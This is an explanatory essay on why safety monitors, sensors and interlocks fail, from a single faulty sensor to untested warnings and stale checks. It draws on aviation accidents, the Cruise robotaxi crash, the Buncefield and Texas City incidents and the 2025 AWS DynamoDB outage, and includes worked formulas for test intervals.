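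When the left gear touched down, 1,275 metres of the 2,800-metre runway remained. The aircraft was moving at 154 knots over the ground, partly because of a tailwind, and needed an average deceleration of about 2.5 metres per second squared to stop in that distance. Because of the delay, it covered about 300 metres before the wheel brakes began to work. It ran off the end, hit an earth bank and caught fire, and two of the 70 people on board died.

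The Polish investigators put the crew's decisions first among the causes and treated the design of the braking systems as a contributing factor. *Appendix: Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report* attributes the late braking both to a very light touchdown and to the uncompressed left leg. A slower, firmer landing would probably have satisfied the interlock's rule at once. But crews have good reason to carry extra speed when they expect gusts, so the rule was most likely to fail in the weather that made prompt braking most important.

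### One sensor behind the controller and the warning

Lion Air flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. An automatic system called MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down. Indonesian investigators found that MCAS relied on a single sensor, which was giving wrong information (Los Angeles Times, 2019).

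The sensor measured the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift. The aircraft was not close to a stall, but its left sensor read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS lowered the nose in response.

The same sensor also fed the captain's stall warning, which shakes the control column, and affected the airspeed and altitude on his displays. The stall warning therefore agreed with MCAS, but this was not evidence of a stall. Similarly, the two tablets at Malpensa agreed because both held the same wrong weight.

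The aircraft's other angle-of-attack sensor, on the right side, was working. An "AOA DISAGREE" message was supposed to appear when the two sensors' readings differed. According to the investigators' list of contributing factors, reproduced by World of Aviation, Boeing had not correctly enabled this alert on the 737 MAX. The software displayed it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which Lion Air had not bought.

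The alert probably would not have saved flight 610. Boeing said that pilots did not need it to fly the aircraft. The crew already faced a shaking control column and conflicting airspeeds, and they would not have learned about MCAS from the alert. Their manuals did not explain MCAS either.

The alert might have done more good a day earlier, when a logbook entry about the sensor could have informed the decision to let the aircraft fly again. The faulty sensor was a second-hand part that, The Independent reported, nobody had properly tested before installing it. It malfunctioned on the previous flight, when a third pilot travelling in the cockpit helped the crew recover, and the airline put the aircraft back into service the next morning. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* describes the investigators' view that, without the alert, the crew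 could not record the sensor fault for the mechanics.

Boeing's choice of a single sensor met all the certification requirements because Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize and counteract a wrong movement of the nose. The crew's expected reaction served as the check on the sensor, but Boeing's assumption was incorrect.

### Where was the pedestrian?

The earlier cases involve a few simple signals. A driverless car has cameras, radar, lidar (a laser scanner), and software trained on examples to recognize and track objects. But its next action may still depend on one uncertain estimate.

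On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, but hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and ran over her. It stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then drove about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 miles per hour, with her trapped underneath. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash for Cruise, which filed a partly redacted copy of the analysis with a California regulator (Cruise, 2024).

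After a collision, Cruise's software chose between stopping immediately and pulling over out of traffic. The choice depended on several estimates.

- **Contact.** The software detected the collision correctly.
- **Type of object.** It had lost its steady classification of the pedestrian, but it treated anything that was not a motor vehicle as a vulnerable person. Exponent therefore concluded that the lost classification did not affect the response.
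- **Location of the impact.** It estimated whether the impact was at the front, rear, left or right from the object's tracked position just before contact. The car's own body hid almost all of the pedestrian from the relevant lidar sensors. Only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, was visible, and the software wrongly concluded that she was beside the car.
- **Position on the road.** The car was already in the outermost lane, where it could have remained. A mislabelled lane edge in its map made the software treat the position as unacceptable.

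The car classified the collision as a side impact, which called for a less severe response than a frontal one, so it tried to pull over. It used the pedestrian's last tracked position as a proxy for her current one, although the collision itself was likely to move her. These estimates did not establish whether the space under and around the car was clear.

A wide-angle camera on the left side did capture evidence of her real position, showing her feet and lower legs from the impact until the car finally stopped. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them, so the images never changed the decision. Adding a camera would not have fixed this, because the existing camera already had the view, but what it showed did not reach the logic that chose the manoeuvre.

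A signal meant for mechanical trouble stopped the car. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, and the left rear wheel began to turn differently from the others. Almost six seconds after the impact, this mismatch put the car into a degraded mode that made it stop. Like the acceleration monitor for aircraft, the check measured an effect of the problem without identifying the cause. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the car might otherwise have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

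Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed, and concluded that the root cause of the second movement was the car's misclassification of the collision as a side impact. Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, considers this too narrow. The car had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute, and one of its cameras had recorded the Nissan hitting her. He argues that the car should not have moved again without at least an override from a remote operator. The two accounts are compatible, since Exponent explains why the existing logic made the car pull over and Koopman asks why so little evidence was required before it moved. His question matters more for whether the checks observe every relevant condition, because a correct "front" label would have prevented this outcome but still not shown where the pedestrian was. Both accounts depend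 largely on material that Cruise supplied or commissioned.

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. It told NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, that after some collisions the cars could try to pull over when they should not, for example when a pedestrian was low on the ground in the car's path. The company said the updated software would have kept the car stationary in the October crash, but that does not establish how the software would handle other cases.

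### Better signals and comparisons

The obvious remedy is to measure the state itself. For the valve at Three Mile Island, that meant a sensor on the valve instead of on the command, and after the accident US regulators required a direct indication of valve position. For the tower at Texas City, it meant a gauge that covered the full height. Direct measurement removes some of the steps between state and signal where a fault can go unnoticed, but rarely all of them. A switch on a valve's stem detects the stem's position, for example, but a worn valve can leak with its stem fully down. Some states also can't practically be measured directly, such as the grip a tyre will have on a wet runway five seconds from now.

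Another remedy is a second signal. It helps most if it works by a different physical principle, because identical sensors often fail for the same reason. Suppose each of two sensors is wrong on one flight in a thousand. If their faults are independent, both will be wrong on one flight in a million. Now suppose one fault in twenty comes from a shared cause, such as ice or a bad calibration procedure. Both will then be wrong on about 50 flights in a million, and comparing them may not reveal the error, since the shared cause may shift both readings in the same direction. These rates are invented, but they show how a small share of faults with a common cause can account for most of the cases in which both sensors are wrong.

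At Three Mile Island, the temperature of the relief valve's outlet pipe was a second signal of whether the valve had closed, since it depended on escaping coolant and not on the command to close. It didn't help because a small leak had already raised the normal reading. A second signal has to differ clearly between the safe and unsafe states, and the people or software using it have to know which readings indicate the unsafe state.

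A monitor can also compare a reading with what a model of the process predicts. At Texas City, counting the liquid going in and out would have been enough to show that the level reading was wrong. Feeding 20,000 barrels a day from 9:52 a.m. to 1 p.m. adds about 2,600 barrels, enough to fill roughly 120 feet of the tower, which was 12.5 feet across inside and held about 3,700 barrels in total. The transmitter's five-foot span held only about 110 barrels, which the feed supplied every eight minutes. Almost nothing was leaving the bottom, so a slowly falling level was impossible within minutes of the start, hours before the explosion.

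Such a model cannot replace the gauge. If the flow meters are off by 2% of the feed rate, the calculated volume drifts by about 17 barrels an hour, and after six or seven hours the error is as large as the gauge's whole span. Comparing the two is useful for finding gross contradictions, but it is a poor way to determine the exact level.

Models also rest on assumptions that an accident can make false. The operators at Three Mile Island compared their readings with a mental model in which a full pressurizer meant a full cooling system. A computer using the same model would have reached the same wrong conclusion. A plausibility check is safest when it relies on something that remains true during the fault, such as the conservation of mass.

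### When the monitor should answer "unknown"

Many monitors can only sound an alarm or stay silent, so they must do one or the other even when they lack information. At Texas City, a liquid level above the instrument's range appeared as an ordinary percentage. The Cruise car's software classified a pedestrian whom the sensors could barely detect as an object at the car's side. A third output, "unknown", would distinguish a condition that has been confirmed from one that nothing has contradicted.

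Koopman proposes that a driverless car should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who may be under the vehicle. If any position is unclear, the car should wait for a remote operator. In the October crash, a remote assistance centre connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but the car had already started to pull over.

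Waiting can also cause harm. A stopped car blocks traffic and can obstruct emergency vehicles, and Cruise had already faced public criticism for this. Let *p* be the probability that someone is under the car given everything its sensors have recorded, *H* the harm from moving if someone is there, and *c* the harm from a short wait. Waiting is better when *pH* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*H*. If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane for a minute, the car should wait unless the probability is below one in 10,000. The estimate of *p* is the weak point, particularly with learned perception, because software that has lost track of a person may also assign a low probability to anyone being there. A rule that treats the person's position as unknown after any collision with a possible pedestrian avoids that problem but causes more unnecessary stops.

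A check that reports "unknown" is useful only if that result leads to a safe action. A parked car can stay where it is, and a refinery can stop feeding a tower. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors and stay inactive if they disagree, which is acceptable because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. An aircraft that has just touched down at 154 knots cannot pause. If its computers cannot determine whether it has landed, they risk either withholding the brakes on the ground or releasing the spoilers in the air, and the designers have to decide in advance which risk to take.

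## Monitors that are switched off or have failed unnoticed

A take-off warning should work only during take-off. In flight the flaps are normally retracted, and a crew that is still taxiing may not have set them yet, so designers switch the warning off at those times. On the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, a family of twin-engine airliners from the 1980s, the logic is roughly this:

alarm = power available AND aircraft on the ground AND throttles advanced AND configuration wrong

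Only the last term depends on the flaps and the other items listed in the rules. If any other term is false, or if the part that supplies it has failed, the horn stays silent wherever the flaps are. The horn is also silent during a correct take-off, so the crew cannot hear the difference. Investigators have traced missing warnings to the throttle position, the ground signal and the power supply.

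### An arming point too high for cold air

On 26 December 1968, Pan Am flight 799, a Boeing 707 freighter, took off from Elmendorf Air Force Base in Alaska with its flaps retracted. It crashed just beyond the runway, killing all three crew members. The first officer had lowered the flaps, but the captain raised them again, following the airline's cold-weather procedure for preventing ice. When the first officer learned of this, he said they should not forget to lower them again. Flaps appeared on the taxi checklist but not on the one crews ran just before take-off.

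The horn should have warned the crew. It armed only when the thrust levers had moved at least 42 degrees, which the designers took as a sign that the crew was starting a take-off. In very cold weather, the air is dense and the engines give take-off thrust at a smaller lever angle. The levers never reached 42 degrees, so the warning stayed off although none of its parts had broken.

Boeing already knew of the problem and had issued a service bulletin in January 1967 recommending that airlines lower the arming point to 25 degrees. Pan Am's engineers decided that the bulletin did not apply to their aircraft and left no record of why. US investigators named the warning's weakness in cold weather as one cause of the crash, along with the checklist, the airline's handling of service bulletins and the pressure of a rushed departure. The FAA made the lower arming point mandatory in May 1969.

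The cold did two things at Elmendorf. It gave the captain a reason to raise the flaps, and it kept the warning from arming.

A lower arming point can cause false alarms, because pilots also use bursts of power to taxi. On 16 August 1987, the captain of an MD-82 that had just landed at Saginaw, Michigan, added power for a sharp turn, and a synthetic voice called out "flaps, flaps" even though the aircraft was not taking off. Frequent false alarms give crews a reason to ignore or disconnect the warning.

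The warning can also fail to arm when the throttle levers pass the arming point. *Accident involving a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82 (MD-82) aircraft, registration EC-HFP*, by Spain's air-accident investigation commission (CIAIAC), describes the crash of Delta flight 1141, a Boeing 727, at Dallas-Fort Worth in August 1988. Its crew also took off without flaps, and 14 people died. The warning depended on a switch that closes when the third engine's throttle moves forward. The switch did not close, and US investigators found contamination on its contacts.

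### One relay for the heater and the warning

The Spanish investigation mainly examined the crash of Spanair flight 5022, an MD-82, at Madrid-Barajas on 20 August 2008, which killed 154 of the 172 people on board. The crew had not extended the flaps or the slats (the movable panels on the wing's leading edge), and the take-off warning did not sound.

Switches on the MD-80's nose landing gear detect when the aircraft is on the ground. When the aircraft's weight compresses the leg, the switches close and send current to a set of relays, which are electrically operated switches. One relay, R2-5, has four sets of contacts, each serving a different system. One set activates the take-off warning on the ground. Another powers a heater in flight that keeps ice off the outside air temperature probe.

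If the relay's coil receives no current, all four sets of contacts move to their flight positions. This default is sensible for the probe heater, because an iced probe in flight is more serious than a hot one at the gate. But it also switches off the take-off warning, which would be safer if the same relay defaulted to its ground positions.

| Situation | Probe heater | Take-off warning |
|---|---|---|
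| In flight, relay working | On | Off |
| On the ground, relay working | Off | Active |
| On the ground, no current in the coil | On | Off |
| On the ground, heater contacts stuck together | On | Active |

A crew sees an abnormally high temperature reading when the heater is on at the gate. The reading is the same in the last two rows, although the warning works in only one of them. Somebody has to test the warning itself to tell the two cases apart.

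The condition in the third row had contributed to an incident a year earlier, in June 2007, when an MD-83 took off from Lanzarote with its flaps and slats retracted and no warning. The circuit breaker that feeds this group of relays was open, so the warning system received a signal on the runway that the aircraft was in flight. The aircraft rolled violently from side to side, several times to about 60 degrees, before it gained enough speed to fly normally. It returned and landed safely.

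The Spanair aircraft's flight recorder showed the heater running on the ground six times in three days, which some crews did not notice. On 20 August the crew of flight 5022 noticed when the temperature reading reached 104°C, and they left the runway and returned to the stand. Technicians opened the breaker that feeds the heater and released the aircraft under the minimum equipment list, which sets out the items that may be out of order on a flight. Opening the breaker stopped the heating but did not affect the take-off warning or repair the cause of the fault.

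The maintenance manual had a procedure for a heater that fails to heat in flight but none for a heater that runs on the ground. CIAIAC found that the technicians had not consulted the manual.

A dead relay would explain both the hot probe and the silent horn, but the evidence does not establish that this is what happened. Investigators recovered the relay and had it examined three times, and its coil worked. The third examination, in March 2011, showed that the heater contacts had at some time fused and later separated, which would explain why the heater ran on the ground only some of the time. But when investigators clamped one set of contacts, the other sets still moved normally, so fused heater contacts would have left the warning active, as in the bottom row of the table.

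A loss of current to the coil would have disabled the warning, but other equipment on the same supply appears to have been working. A false in-flight signal would have made the left engine idle about 15% faster than the right on the ground, but the recorder showed both idling at similar speeds. The false signal would also have lit a fault light for the stall warning. The crew or technicians would probably have noticed the light, because they were all looking for a fault in the cockpit.

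Other parts could have failed instead, including the wires to the relay's warning contacts and the switches on the throttles. The crash and fire had destroyed or badly damaged these parts, so investigators could not test them. CIAIAC concluded that the reason for the warning's failure "could not be reliably established". The hot probe may have been unrelated to the failure.

The hot probe was still a good reason to test the warning. In 72 of 90 similar cases that airlines reported to Boeing between 2000 and 2008, the fault was in this relay. (The investigation's list of findings gives 71 of 103, a total that includes 13 cases the investigators had set aside in their analysis.) When investigators simulated a loss of power to the relay on a parked MD-88, the warning did not sound when the throttles were advanced, and the high probe temperature was the only abnormal reading. On an aircraft with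 that fault, disconnecting the heater would remove the only visible sign that the warning was off.

The equipment list could have closed this gap. It required a test of the take-off warning before a flight with a broken parking-brake indicator, but not before a flight with a faulty probe heater. CIAIAC recommended requiring the test in both cases. The FAA and Boeing objected to how the technicians used the list. In their view, a heater that runs at the wrong time is not "inoperative", so the entry that permitted the flight did not apply.

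### A failure light that did not show a loss of power

About two hours after its warning had called out "flaps, flaps" at Saginaw, the MD-82 crashed on takeoff from Detroit as Northwest flight 255, again with its flaps and slats retracted. It hit a light pole beyond the runway, then a building and the ground, killing 154 of the 155 people on board and two on the ground. According to NTSB's *Northwest Airlines Flight 255, McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, N312RC*, the aircraft would have cleared the pole by 500 feet with only the slats extended.

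NTSB's *Northwest Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, N312RC, Detroit Metropolitan Wayne County Airport* (1988) describes how investigators narrowed down the cause of a silent take-off warning. The electronic unit that produced all the spoken warnings had three internal power supplies. The second supply fed both the take-off warning and the captain's stall warning, and the third fed the first officer's stall warning. When both stall warnings work, two speakers play the word "stall" slightly out of step, which produces an audible echo. The cockpit recording of the crash had no echo, and the pitch of the voice matched the first officer's channel, so the second supply must have been dead.

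The unit survived the crash almost undamaged and passed every test afterwards. The wires leading to it were intact, and the electrical bus that fed them had been working. By elimination, the power had stopped at circuit breaker P-40, behind the captain's seat.

The cockpit had a light for failures of the warning unit, but it did not respond to this one. The unit tested about 80% of its internal components and switched on the light if it found a fault. When a power supply received no input, the test logic treated the lack of output as normal. Investigators opened the same breaker on a similar aircraft, and the light stayed off.

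McDonnell Douglas had certified the design using a failure analysis, which lists how each part can fail and what happens next. The analysis wrongly stated that losing input power would turn on the light. The FAA approved the analysis, and one of its engineers later testified that the agency would have approved a correct version too, because it classed the warning as non-essential and pilots had other ways to check their flaps. The manufacturer's design director testified that the light was there to help mechanics find a broken unit.

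NTSB could not determine why the breaker had stopped passing current, and left three explanations open.

- **Somebody opened it.** A crew might do this to silence a nuisance alarm. The cockpit recording contained no such alarm, however, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had touched the breaker.
- **It tripped and nobody noticed.** A brief overload could have opened it. The first officer's check of the breaker panels before engine start took no more than two seconds, and the breaker might also have tripped after that.
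- **It was closed but did not conduct.** Investigators tested 19 breakers from the warning units of other Northwest MD-82s. After a few cycles, three of them passed no current although they were latched closed, because of dirt or a thin film on the contacts.

In the third case, even someone who checked the panel carefully would have seen nothing wrong. The only way to find such a fault is to try to set off the warning.

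The Saginaw alarm suggests that the warning still had power two hours before the crash. The airline required crews to test the warning when they took over an aircraft, and this crew had taken over at Minneapolis, several flights earlier. So the warning probably failed after the last required test. A test at the gate in Detroit would have revealed the failure if the breaker had already stopped conducting.

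### Interlocks that did not hold

Interlocks can have the same kind of hidden fault, and operators may come to rely on one without ever having seen it work.

On the night of 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream IV business jet ran off the end of the runway while trying to take off from Hanscom Field in Bedford, Massachusetts. It caught fire, and all seven people on board died. The crew had not released the gust lock, which holds the rudder, ailerons and elevators still while the aircraft is parked so that wind cannot damage them. With the elevators locked, the pilots could not raise the nose.

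The gust lock's interlock was supposed to stop the throttle levers from moving more than 6 degrees while the lock was on, too little to attempt a take-off. US investigators tested nine other aircraft of the type and found that the levers moved three to four times as far. The accident crew was able to set enough power to accelerate past their rotation speed.

Gulfstream had relied on engineering drawings, without a functional test on the aircraft, to show that the interlock met the certification requirement, and the FAA did not detect the mistake. The interlock had been inadequate since the type entered service in the 1980s, but crews who always released the gust lock had no reason to notice. A pre-flight check that moves the controls through their full range would have directly revealed that the elevators were locked. The recorder showed that these two pilots had skipped the complete check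 before 98% of their previous 175 take-offs.

The fuel depot at Buncefield, north of London, had a separate switch in case its ordinary level gauge failed. At about 3 a.m. on 11 December 2005, the gauge stuck while petrol was flowing into a large storage tank. The reading stopped rising, so the alarms that depended on it did not sound. The separate high-level switch near the top of the tank should then have sounded an alarm and shut off the flow, but it did neither. Petrol spilled from the tank and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded at about 6 a.m. and injured 43 people.

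British investigators found that the switch had a lever for testing it without filling the tank. A padlock had to hold the lever in its working position. Without the padlock, the lever could drop to a position where the switch no longer responded to a high level. The supplier had not explained this to the people who installed and maintained the switch, or to the site's operators. Nobody had fitted the padlock, which may well have looked like a protection against tampering.

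The switch was independent of the gauge in the usual sense, with its own sensor and its own path to the shut-off. That independence gives little protection if the second device is already inoperable when the first one fails. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, so the site depended on the switch much more often than its designers would have expected.

### How often to test

A simple formula estimates the fraction of time that an undetected failure keeps a regularly tested monitor from working. It uses λ, the rate of undetected failures per hour, and *T*, the time between tests. It assumes that every test finds any failure and that someone repairs the failure before the monitor returns to use.

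Right after a test, the monitor works. After *t* hours, the probability that it has failed is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is very close to λ*t* when λ*t* is small. This probability rises in a nearly straight line from 0 just after one test to λ*T* just before the next. Its average is half the final value:

average probability of being dead ≈ λ*T*/2

Suppose a take-off warning fails undetected once in 10,000 hours of operation, so λ = 0.0001 per hour. With a test every 10 hours, the average probability that the warning has failed is 0.0001 × 10/2 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000. With a test every 2 hours, it is 0.0001, or one in 10,000. Testing five times as often makes the warning one-fifth as likely to have failed, without any change to its parts.

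This is roughly the difference between testing daily and testing before each flight. The Spanair aircraft took off five times on 19 August 2008, between about 8 a.m. and 6:30 p.m., but the airline required a test of the warning only before the first flight of the day.

For take-offs, the benefit is larger than the formula gives. The formula averages over the whole interval, but the crew need the warning only at take-off, soon after a pre-flight test. Suppose an aircraft makes five flights a day, two operating hours apart, and the test always comes 15 minutes before take-off. With the same λ, the chances that the warning is not working at take-off are as follows.

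| Take-off of the day | One test a day | A test before every flight |
|---|---|---|
| First | 25 in a million | 25 in a million |
| Second | 225 in a million | 25 in a million |
| Third | 425 in a million | 25 in a million |
| Fourth | 625 in a million | 25 in a million |
| Fifth | 825 in a million | 25 in a million |
| Average | 425 in a million | 25 in a million |

On this schedule, the per-flight test reduces the average by a factor of 17. The remaining 25 in a million comes from failures in the 15 minutes between the test and take-off. The NTSB also noted that a test before every flight will not alert the crew to a failure that happens afterwards.

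In September 1987, a few weeks after the Detroit crash, McDonnell Douglas sent a telex to all operators of the type recommending the test before every flight. Twenty-one years later, Spanair's checklist still did not include it. The manufacturer's manual called for a test on the first flight of the day and on "through flights", but did not define "through flights".

After the Madrid crash, EASA made the test mandatory before every flight for operators in the European Union. The FAA's *Importance of Standard Operating Procedures (SOP)* (2008) quotes EASA's concern that some operators' procedures "no longer reflect the initial intent" of the 1987 recommendation. The FAA only advised airlines to review their procedures. CIAIAC considered that too weak and asked the FAA to make the test mandatory, which would also influence countries outside Europe.

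### What the formula assumes

The failure rate in the example is invented, and a real one would be hard to find. The NTSB noted that airlines seldom report faults in circuit breakers. Neither Boeing nor the maker of the R2-5 relay had data on how long these relays last in service, and airlines do not track them individually.

The formula also treats λ as constant, so it assumes that an old relay is no more likely to fail in the next hour than a new one. But the risk grows with age for contacts that wear or slowly tarnish, so a fleet-wide average will understate the risk for the oldest aircraft. If the relay from the Madrid crash was the aircraft's original one, it had gone through an estimated 56,000 cycles, against a minimum design life of 100,000.

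Intermittent faults are harder to detect, because the fault has to be present during the test. None of the six heater episodes on the Spanair aircraft occurred before the first flight of a day, when the crew would also have tested the warning. On 19 August the heater ran on the ground before the last four take-offs but not before the first. If the same fault had been disabling the warning, the warning would still have passed its test each morning. Technicians who investigated the earlier reports could not reproduce the heating.

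The test must also exercise the whole warning system. On the MD-82, the crew advance the throttles before configuring the aircraft for takeoff and listen for the horn and spoken messages. This uses the throttle switches, ground signal, power supply, electronic unit and speakers. A button that only played the sound would leave most of these untested.

The effect of a partial test can be surprisingly large. Suppose that a test before every flight finds 90% of failures, and that only an overhaul every 10,000 hours finds the rest. The formula then applies to each group separately:

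- failures the test finds: 0.00009 × 2/2 = 0.00009
- failures it does not find: 0.00001 × 10,000/2 = 0.05

The monitor is now not working about 5% of the time, and nearly all of that comes from the tenth of failures that the test misses. Testing every hour instead of every two hours would therefore make almost no difference. Testing more of the chain, or bringing the overhaul forward, would help much more.

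The interlock at Bedford was inadequate from the start and did not fail over time, so no failure rate λ describes the fault. It needed one realistic test before the aircraft entered service, and it did not get one. Buncefield violates a different assumption, that a test leaves the monitor in working order. Somebody could lift the lever, hear the alarm, and then disable the switch by letting go of the lever. More frequent tests would not have helped.

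Multiplying the chance that the warning has failed by the chance that the crew forgets the flaps gives too low a figure if one cause contributes to both, as the cold did at Elmendorf. For example, if crews leave the flaps retracted on 10 take-offs in a million, and the warning does not work on 425 in a million, multiplying the two suggests that both happen together about four times in a billion take-offs. At Madrid the hot probe sent the crew back to the stand, and CIAIAC found that they then left out or rushed several checklist items, including the flaps. If the relay's failure both heated the probe and disabled the warning, it also made the crew more likely to need the warning.

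If a monitor signals its own failure, the failure can be found without waiting for a test. Automatic self-testing reduces *T* in the formula to seconds for the failures it can detect and leaves it unchanged for the others. The warning unit at Detroit tested itself continuously but gave no sign that it had lost power. The NTSB wanted the failure light to also indicate a loss of input power.

CIAIAC pointed to an inconsistency in the rules behind both crashes. An MD-80 may not depart with a take-off warning known to be broken, but regulators had classed the warning as non-essential, so it needed neither a backup nor any indication that it had failed. A crew could therefore break the rule without knowing it. The commission asked EASA and the FAA to require either that no single failure can disable a take-off warning or that the crew receive a clear notice when it fails.

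## Changes between the check and the action

A monitor that has just passed its own test can still give an "all clear" that is out of date by the time the action starts. The risk depends on how long the delay is between the check and the action, how fast the relevant conditions can change, and whether anyone repeats the check.

### Thirty-five minutes in the snow

On the evening of 22 March 1992, USAir flight 405, a Fokker F-28 jet with 51 people on board, was preparing to leave New York's LaGuardia airport in wet snow, with the temperature just below freezing. Ground crews de-iced it at about 8:26 p.m., but one of their trucks then broke down behind it and blocked it for about 20 minutes. The captain asked for a second de-icing, which ended at about 9 p.m. The aircraft began its take-off about 35 minutes later, stalled just after leaving the ground and crashed, killing 27 people.

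NTSB's *Takeoff Stall in Icing Conditions* (1993) found that the wings were clear when the aircraft left the gate, but ice formed on them while the aircraft taxied and queued. According to the manufacturer's wind-tunnel data, even ice grains one or two millimetres across, at about one per square centimetre of the upper surface, reduce this wing's lift by 22% near the ground and 33% higher up.

The airline told crews to examine the wings carefully if more than 20 minutes had passed since de-icing. The first officer recalled lighting up the right wing and looking at it at least three times. About five minutes before take-off he said it "looks pretty good to me from what I can see". He was looking from 30 to 40 feet away, through a closed window that was probably wet. Investigators later tried the same view on another F-28 and agreed that it would be difficult to tell a wet leading edge from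 one covered in clear ice. The second check was recent enough, but the wing would have looked much the same with or without clear ice.

The crew also had poor information about how long they would wait. Controllers reported delays only in steps of 15 minutes beyond the normal taxi time. The normal taxi time for this runway was 8 minutes, so a crew could wait 37 minutes and still be told of a "15-minute delay".

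The NTSB named two probable causes. The airline industry and the FAA had not given crews suitable procedures and criteria for delays in icing weather, and this crew took off without being sure that the wings were clear. The captain also raised the nose about 5 knots too early, which the NTSB considered a contributing factor.

### How long a check stays valid

De-icing fluid lowers the freezing point of the water on a wing. Falling snow dilutes the fluid until the mixture can freeze again. The holdover time is the estimated time before this happens. The NTSB estimated a holdover time of about 11 minutes for the conditions at LaGuardia, less than a third of the actual delay.

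A holdover time is an example of a more general limit. Let *m* be the safety margin at the time of the check, and *r* the fastest rate at which the state can worsen. After a time *t*, the state has worsened by at most *rt*, so the check remains valid as long as *rt* is less than *m*:

*t* < *m*/*r*

Snow was falling at LaGuardia at a rate equivalent to 0.09 inches of water an hour, or about 0.038 mm a minute. Eleven minutes of this snow amounts to 0.42 mm of water, which can serve as the margin *m*. In 35 minutes the wings were exposed to about 1.3 mm, three times the margin. If the snow had fallen twice as fast, the margin would have lasted five and a half minutes.

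The same limit applies on much shorter timescales. Suppose a robot confirms that nobody is within 2 metres of its arm, and people nearby approach at no more than 2 metres a second. The result is guaranteed to hold for only one second, and the robot's computing time uses up part of that. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a robot's surroundings keep changing while it senses and computes, so its target can be out of date before it moves.

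The limit is a guarantee only if *r* is the maximum rate, and for ice nobody knows that rate exactly. More than 30 variables can influence how long the fluid works. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes an FAA warning that heavy precipitation, strong wind or jet blast can shorten the protection to less than the shortest time in the published range.

The clock also has to start when de-icing begins, because snow falls on the first part of the wing while the crew are still spraying the rest. The NTSB found that de-icing a large aircraft with two trucks took 12 minutes on average. In that evening's snow, the protection on the first areas could have run out before the trucks finished.

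The FAA's *Holdover Time Guidelines* (2026) lists current times by type of fluid, temperature and weather. In frost, at −1°C or warmer, Type I, a thin fluid, protects an aluminium wing for 45 minutes, while undiluted Type IV, a thicker fluid, lasts 12 hours. Each winter's edition replaces the previous one. For 2026–27, the FAA shortened some of the general times for Type IV because it had added new fluids to the list.

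The FAA describes its frost table as "for departure planning only" and tells crews to use it with a check before take-off. The crash of Air Florida flight 90 in Washington in January 1982 shows why that check matters. The plane had taken off about 50 minutes after de-icing. Code7700's *Case Study Air Florida 90* quotes the NTSB's concern that pilots might believe the fluid gave them a guaranteed period of protection and stop watching the wings closely.

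US rules now also provide for a close check of the wings within five minutes of take-off. According to NASA's *A Pilot's Guide to Ground Icing*, somebody must do this from outside the aircraft unless the airline's approved programme specifies otherwise. Five minutes is not a strict limit of the *m*/*r* kind, because once the fluid had stopped working, the snow at LaGuardia could in principle have deposited enough ice to match the wind-tunnel grains in ten seconds to a minute. That estimate is pessimistic, since it assumes all the snow froze where it landed. Even so, a clear wing five minutes before take-off is good evidence, but not proof, that the wing is clear at take-off.

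### A warning after lift-off

An alarm given during the action can also be correct but too late. Flight 405's stall warning started between two and three seconds after lift-off and less than eight seconds before the first impact. The NTSB concluded that the aircraft was in an unrecoverable stall within seconds of lift-off.

The *m*/*r* limit also applies here, with *m* as the margin left when the alarm sounds. The alarm is useful only if *m*/*r* is longer than the operator needs to respond. On flight 405, ice had eliminated that margin. The warning was set for a clean wing and started at an angle of attack of about 12 degrees, but according to the NTSB's analysis, ice had lowered the wing's stall angle near the ground from 12 degrees to 9.

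The take-off roll gave no earlier sign of trouble. Ice adds little drag until the nose comes up, and the aircraft accelerated normally, so even an acceleration monitor would probably not have sounded an alarm.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, a stale check disabled DynamoDB in Amazon's Northern Virginia data centres. DynamoDB is a database service that many other Amazon services depend on. Programs find it by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns the numerical addresses of machines that can handle the request.

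The *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), by AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing division, explains how the company kept those addresses up to date. A program called the Planner regularly produced new plans listing the machines that should receive traffic. Amazon ran three copies of another program, the Enactor, so that updates would continue if one failed. Each copy independently applied the plans to DynamoDB's network names, or endpoints.

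1. The first Enactor picked up a plan and checked, once, that it was newer than the plan already in use. It was, so the Enactor began to update the endpoints one by one.
2. It ran into unusually long delays and had to retry several endpoints.
3. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans. The second Enactor took one of the newest and quickly applied it everywhere.
4. The second Enactor then started a clean-up process, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
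5. At the same time, the first Enactor reached the main regional endpoint and replaced the new plan with its own, which by now was very old. Its check had become stale and did not prevent this.
6. The clean-up process deleted the old plan. Because that plan was now in use, the deletion removed every address for the endpoint and left an empty record.

From 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, programs that looked up the endpoint could not connect. The deletion had also left the system in an inconsistent state, so no Enactor could apply another plan. Engineers repaired it by hand and restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m. The wider disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m.

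Each update was a transaction, so it happened either completely or not at all, even if two Enactors tried to update the same endpoint. This prevented a mixture of two plans, but an old plan could still replace a new one because the Enactor had compared their ages before the transaction began.

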